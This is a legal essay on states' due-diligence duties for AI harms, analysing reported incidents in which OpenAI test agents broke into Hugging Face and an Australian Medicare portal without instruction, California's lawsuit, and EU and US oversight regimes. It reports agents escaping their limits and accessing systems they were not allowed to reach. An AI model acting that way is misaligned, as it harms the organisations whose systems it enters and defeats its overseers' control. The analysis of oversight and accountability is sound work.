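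Suppose one of the five datasets had belonged to a French hospital and contained patients' records. France would first have to establish what the US government knew before July. The general risk was publicly known. OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. If the no-harm principle covers stolen data, which is disputed, that risk was enough to require the US to take care before the break-in.

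The Corfu Channel principle would be harder to satisfy. OpenAI had specific internal warnings. It reports that agents communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May, and that agents compromised an internal system and caused an outage in early July. But a company's knowledge does not automatically count as its government's. France would have to show that US officials had heard of these events, or would have heard of them through reasonable oversight. The complaint says OpenAI claims it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later. If OpenAI was unaware of the attack, France would struggle to argue that the US government should have known of it. France would do better to argue that the government should have known about the unsafe tests.

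The position changed on 21 July, when OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its models had caused the break-in, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reported. Fifteen US states then demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also accessed data from some US government websites, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. By November, Xinhua reports, California was alleging that OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

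If a similar test injured someone in France now, the US government could hardly deny constructive knowledge. It would know of a particular company, a type of test and a repeated failure, which is much closer to the case of Albania's minefield than to general notice about AI. State attorneys general hold some of this knowledge, but international law treats the United States as a single state and counts the conduct of officials at every level as its own, so what those officials know probably counts as US knowledge too.

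### The Australian case

The hack of an Australian government website, which van Benthem mentions, did have a foreign victim. According to Stone's *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (2026), the site was a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The AI agent entered it on 18 June and gained high-level access to write files to the server. The Australian government found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, so significant harm would be difficult to show, and Australia would probably have to rely on the Corfu Channel principle.

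The intrusion came a month before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the Hugging Face break-in, and it was also harder to foresee. The agent was looking for figures on medicine spending in an internal test unrelated to hacking. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* described it as perhaps the first time a leading AI model had hacked a government without being told to. When OpenAI apologised, it called the intrusion "a new kind of cyber incident" (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). A claim of novelty is weak evidence that nobody could have foreseen the incident, especially when the company responsible makes it. Still, on 18 June the US government had less reason to expect such an intrusion than it had a few months later.

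Knowledge after the event also matters, because the duty includes stopping and redressing harm. OpenAI says it discovered the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and it told Australia roughly 30 days later. If US officials learned of it in the meantime, they had a reason to warn Australia even if they could not have prevented the intrusion.

The United States could not justify less effort by claiming a lack of capacity, because it is a rich state with experienced cybersecurity agencies. The AI agents had shown that they could enter both private and government systems, and the same abilities could do far more damage in a hospital or a power grid. Under the paper's standard, the risk of such an accident calls for a high level of care, even if it is small.

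### Foreseeability in California's lawsuit

California's case against OpenAI also depends on foreseeability, but under domestic law. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026 under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The state is seeking court orders to end the alleged practices, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, restitution and the surrender of profits.

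California's complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably". Much like Coco and Dias, California treats known unpredictability as a reason for precautions. Its argument is more specific, though, because it also cites the models' hacking skills, the missing safeguards, and signs of escape in the preceding weeks that OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed.

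If California proves all this, it will have shown what OpenAI should have foreseen, but a foreign government would still need to show that the United States should have foreseen it too. The complaint could help because it records what a US public authority believed by mid-November. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. This refusal may explain why officials still don't know about some incidents, but a government that knows a developer is withholding such information has been warned that there is more to find out.

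## What measures count as diligence, and what they require of AI developers

Coco and Dias end their chapter with a list of measures that a state can take against foreseeable harm from AI. They offer it as a guide, and a state may choose other means. They word only some of the measures as obligations.

| Wording | What Coco and Dias say about states |
|---|---|
| Must | Pass clear laws before authorising AI that may foreseeably affect human rights in their jurisdiction; give affected people access to justice and a remedy; in some cases, require meaningful human control by law |
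| Should | Assess AI throughout its life cycle; have independent bodies audit it; protect personal data; fund research into harms; share findings with other states; consider a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons |
| May or could | Keep some human control as a sign of diligence; have developers build in shut-off thresholds and manual overrides; require or encourage companies to set up complaint procedures |

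Coco and Dias do not always word these measures consistently. They write that operators of AI "should" receive training, and a few lines later that operators "must". The difference matters legally because a government that skips a recommended measure has not necessarily failed in its duty if it did something else that was reasonable. Coco and Dias note that international law already requires environmental impact assessments, yet for AI they write only that a diligent state "should" ensure an impact assessment.

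### Impact assessment and technical safeguards

An impact assessment is meant to establish whether a system is predictable enough to use. Assessors examine the system's training data, its accuracy, its behaviour in situations nobody planned for, and how others might foreseeably misuse it. Coco and Dias want the assessment to start at the design stage and continue after release, because a system that learns can change. They also want impartial experts from varied backgrounds to carry it out and to consult the groups the system may affect.

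The findings should lead to technical safeguards. A developer could make a system switch itself off after a set time or when a safety feature degrades, let an operator take over, or set a minimum accuracy below which the system may not act. Developers can also try to write legal standards into the software. Coco and Dias doubt that this will achieve much, because code has to be precise and many legal rules are ambiguous.

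Coco and Dias concede that assessment will leave some unpredictability. Explanation is a harder problem. They call it crucial that people can understand how a system reached a decision. If people cannot, they say, states should avoid machine learning and perhaps return to older symbolic programs, whose rules a programmer can read. Taken literally, that advice would now keep governments from using large language models at all, because nobody can yet fully trace how one arrives at an answer. A more workable rule would require explanations for decisions that affect someone's rights, such as refusing a benefit, and rely on testing elsewhere.

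### Human oversight

Most governments and experts want "meaningful human control" over AI, but they disagree about what it means. Some would have a person authorise each decision. Others would accept a person who can stop the machine, or just careful programming. Coco and Dias would set the level of human control by the system's expected accuracy and by how likely and serious the harm is. They accept that oversight may be unnecessary for harmless uses and may remove the speed that makes AI useful.

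Coco and Dias also warn that having a person oversee an AI system is, by itself, little evidence of diligence. People tend to defer to machines, a habit known as automation bias, and someone who approves hundreds of recommendations a day may stop checking them. Operators can also use the machine's output as a "moral buffer" that lets them go ahead with a plan they would otherwise find uncomfortable. Coco and Dias therefore count oversight as diligence only if the operators have the expertise and independence to overrule the system.

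A court could check this by asking how often a government's operators overrule the system and whether they are right when they do. If they almost never overrule a system with a known error rate, the government should have to explain why.

### Laws, audits, remedies and a moratorium

The firmest obligation on the list is for states to legislate before authorising AI that may affect rights. One reason is that human rights law allows states to limit most rights only where the law provides for it. Police who use facial recognition without a legal basis can violate people's rights even if the software makes no mistakes.

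A law can still fail if it leaves companies to check themselves. Coco and Dias want a trusted independent body to audit proprietary algorithms before approving them for use. But independent experts are hard to find when a few companies employ so many people in the field. The chapter cites the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, where 12 of the 15 members were current or former senior executives of big technology companies. The commission recommended that the United States spend at least $8 billion a year on military AI research.

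Coco and Dias include notice and disclosure in the duty to provide a remedy, because people cannot seek a remedy if they do not know they have grounds for complaint. For example, a job applicant who never learns that software rejected her cannot contest the decision.

Coco and Dias are more tentative about weapons. They say states should consider a moratorium on fully autonomous systems, at least until research makes them predictable and transparent enough. A state that stops alone may fear that its rivals will carry on, and the US commission wanted military AI adopted faster to stay ahead of China and Russia. Coco and Dias therefore want states to seek agreement in the UN talks on autonomous weapons and to share the results of their weapons reviews. But governments seem unlikely to share reviews of their newest weapons.

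The UN human rights office has since taken a firmer line, recommending in a report to the Human Rights Council published on 18 June 2026 that states refrain from using AI, or prohibit it, in policing, border control, welfare and military operations where they cannot effectively reduce the risks, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. García Salamanca, in *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, reads this as effectively shifting the burden of proof to the state, which would have to show that a system is safe before using it. Governments are the customers in these fields, so they can apply the recommendation by declining to buy. But CADE reports that procurement rules often lack binding human rights standards. The office also wants public registers of the AI systems that governments use.

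### AI agents and the case for assurance

In Just Security in 2025, Dias made recommendations on AI agents to both governments and companies. She called for rigorous testing before and after release, systems that detect failures and vulnerabilities, and human oversight of high-stakes decisions. She also recommended limiting an agent's "affordances", meaning the actions its design allows.

Such limits make up for the slowness of human oversight, since an agent may take dozens of steps before its supervisor has read about the first. An agent that can read a calendar but has no access to a bank account cannot lose anyone's savings by mistake. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents can escape such limits, so a diligent regulator would want evidence that the limits hold against the agent in question, not only a description of them.

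Dias also recommends backup systems for critical infrastructure and public education about agents. Unlike the other measures, these let a state protect its own people whatever the government in the developer's country does.

In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (February 2026), Dias argues that AI assurance, such as testing and auditing, can be a form of human rights due diligence insofar as it helps to prevent or reduce harm. A certificate that does neither would therefore not count. A state can fulfil its human rights obligations partly by helping a body of competent assessors to develop, and sometimes by testing systems itself.

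Dias wrote the paper mainly for developing countries and interviewed 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa. Testing is expensive for these countries. When Stanford researchers ran their HELM evaluations on 30 models, access to the closed models cost about $38,000, and running the open ones took an estimated 19,500 hours on specialised processors. Imported tests can also measure the wrong things. A widely used bias test covers race, gender and disability but not caste, so an Indian regulator who relied on it would miss a common form of discrimination.

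Dias suggests that poorer states first work out which AI risks matter most in their own country, using human rights as the baseline, and then choose tools to suit those risks. She does not expect them to copy rich states. When resources are scarce, they should put critical uses such as health care, energy and finance first. They can adapt open-source tests and pool data and computing power with other countries. Where testing a model is too difficult, they can begin with what she calls "low-hanging fruit", such as checking whether a company has sound procedures for managing risk.

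This is a sensible account of reasonable care for a state with limited means. But procedural checks are weak evidence of safety, because a company can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model. Dias recognises this and recommends combining these checks with tests of the systems themselves as far as possible.

### How the duty reaches companies

States owe the duty of due diligence, and they fulfil it by making and enforcing laws that bind companies. International law does not bind AI developers directly.

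Companies have a separate responsibility under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, adopted in 2011, to find, prevent and remedy their own effects on human rights. In Just Security, Dias applies this to the design, development and deployment of agents, but she acknowledges that the commitments are voluntary and cannot be enforced internationally. Although this process is also called due diligence, a government can neglect its own duty even when a developer assesses its risks carefully, and it cannot count a company's promises toward that duty if it knows they are not working.

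The *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2026), sets out the corporate process. A company writes responsible conduct into its policies, identifies actual and potential harms, stops or reduces them, tracks the results, reports on them, and helps provide a remedy where appropriate. The guidance covers developers as well as investors, data suppliers and businesses that only use AI. According to the OECD, all its members, 17 partner governments and the EU back the guidance.

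The guidance remains voluntary. Governments that promote the underlying OECD guidelines run offices called National Contact Points to handle complaints about companies, but the OECD distinguishes its recommendations from legal liability. OECD Watch, a civil society network, complains that the text does not identify the many risks that AI poses to people and the environment. The OECD says it left the list of risks open so the guidance would not go out of date. Each company must therefore decide which risks take priority, although the OECD expects it to justify the choice and consult the people affected.

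In 2025 the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights found that states were increasingly moving from voluntary guidelines to binding legislation on AI and human rights, but that the rules were still fragmented, ReliefWeb reported. The UN human rights office wants a mix of regulation and incentives. According to CADE, it recommends giving supervisory authorities the power to investigate companies in higher-risk fields and require independent audits.

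### Due diligence and risk-based governance

Risk-based governance also requires more care where the danger is greater. The OECD ranks harms by their likelihood and severity. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. Coco and Dias scale the care a state owes in a similar way.

A risk-based law such as the EU AI Act places duties on companies, whereas due diligence in Dias's sense places them on states, including duties towards other states. Due diligence is therefore also a standard for judging the law itself, and a government may have taken too little care if the law is weak, even when all its companies comply.

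Lawmakers usually sort AI uses into categories in advance, and a harmful use can fall outside them. A state's duty of diligence depends instead on what the state knows or should know, so new evidence can require action before anyone amends the law.

A third difference is how much risk is acceptable. Dias observes in the assurance paper that countries tolerate different levels of AI risk, and she suggests that national priorities should shape what each country tests. This makes sense for risks that a population takes for its own benefit, but less sense for risks that cross borders. A country that accepts more danger in return for a larger AI industry cannot accept it on behalf of its neighbours, who have no vote on its laws.

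### The EU and US regimes in 2026

Dias cites the EU AI Act as an example of detailed assurance requirements. Neither she nor Coco has tested the current EU and US regimes against the catalogue, so the assessments that follow are not theirs.

As written, the EU Act fits the catalogue well. It requires providers of high-risk systems to identify and evaluate foreseeable risks and to undergo conformity assessments, which check whether the systems meet the legal requirements. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and border control. But an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

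The delay does not by itself put EU member states in breach. Data protection and discrimination laws still apply, and a government may reasonably wait if regulators and assessors are not ready. But the EU has classed these uses as high-risk, so member states can hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable. If biased recruitment software harms people's rights in 2027, a member state will have to show that its other laws offered real protection and that it enforced them. The delay matters less for AI agents that hack computers abroad, because the Act has separate obligations for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

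The United States has chosen a looser arrangement, with an executive order of June 2026 calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In practice, the government has gone further. On 12 June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

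Early access is a useful form of diligence because it lets officials learn of a danger while they can still act. It also makes it harder for a state to claim that it didn't know about the danger. After the Anthropic episode, the US government would struggle to argue that it lacked the means to stop a dangerous release.

The framework still has gaps. Access shortly before release does not cover earlier internal tests, during which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers. The order also disclaims any licensing requirement, so it gives developers no binding rules to follow. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). Secrecy may be justified for details that would help attackers. But unless the government publishes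 its criteria, neither other states nor people in the United States whose rights are at stake can tell whether it is taking reasonable care.

### Vague standards and weak enforcement

One could object that Coco and Dias's list of measures is too flexible for anyone to tell when a state has failed in its duty. Most of the measures are recommendations or suggestions, and all of them depend on what a state can manage, so two governments could do quite different things and both claim to be diligent.

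The objection goes too far, because some failures are clear. A capable government has not been diligent if it ignores a specific warning, leaves a use it knows to be dangerous wholly unregulated, or refuses to investigate after someone is hurt. But the objection is stronger in the cases that matter most now. The catalogue does not settle whether voluntary testing is enough for a model that can break into government computers, or how reliable an agent's restraints must be. Courts and governments would have to decide these questions over time, and for AI they have barely begun.

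In Just Security, Dias writes that an injured state can turn to international courts, countermeasures or the UN Security Council, but she concedes that no central body enforces the law and that geopolitical divisions often paralyse the Council. Countermeasures also work better for strong states. Dias notes in the assurance paper that the EU's demands on foreign AI companies met with threats of tariffs, and that most developing economies could not withstand such pressure. A small country harmed by an American or Chinese model would have similar trouble using countermeasures against the government responsible.

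García Salamanca points out that the UN human rights office's report also proposes no binding way to make states comply, and ends by inviting them to use the office's advisory services.

Dias wants the UN to appoint an independent expert, called a special rapporteur, to clarify how existing human rights rules apply to AI agents. She would also use two new UN bodies, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In 2026 she also proposed a worldwide network of governments, developers and assurance practitioners.

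None of these bodies could make a state regulate a developer or compensate a victim, but they could help clarify what due diligence requires. Once the scientific panel had described a hazard in a published assessment, governments would find it hard to claim they could not have foreseen it. A rapporteur could then say which precautions a reasonable state would take.
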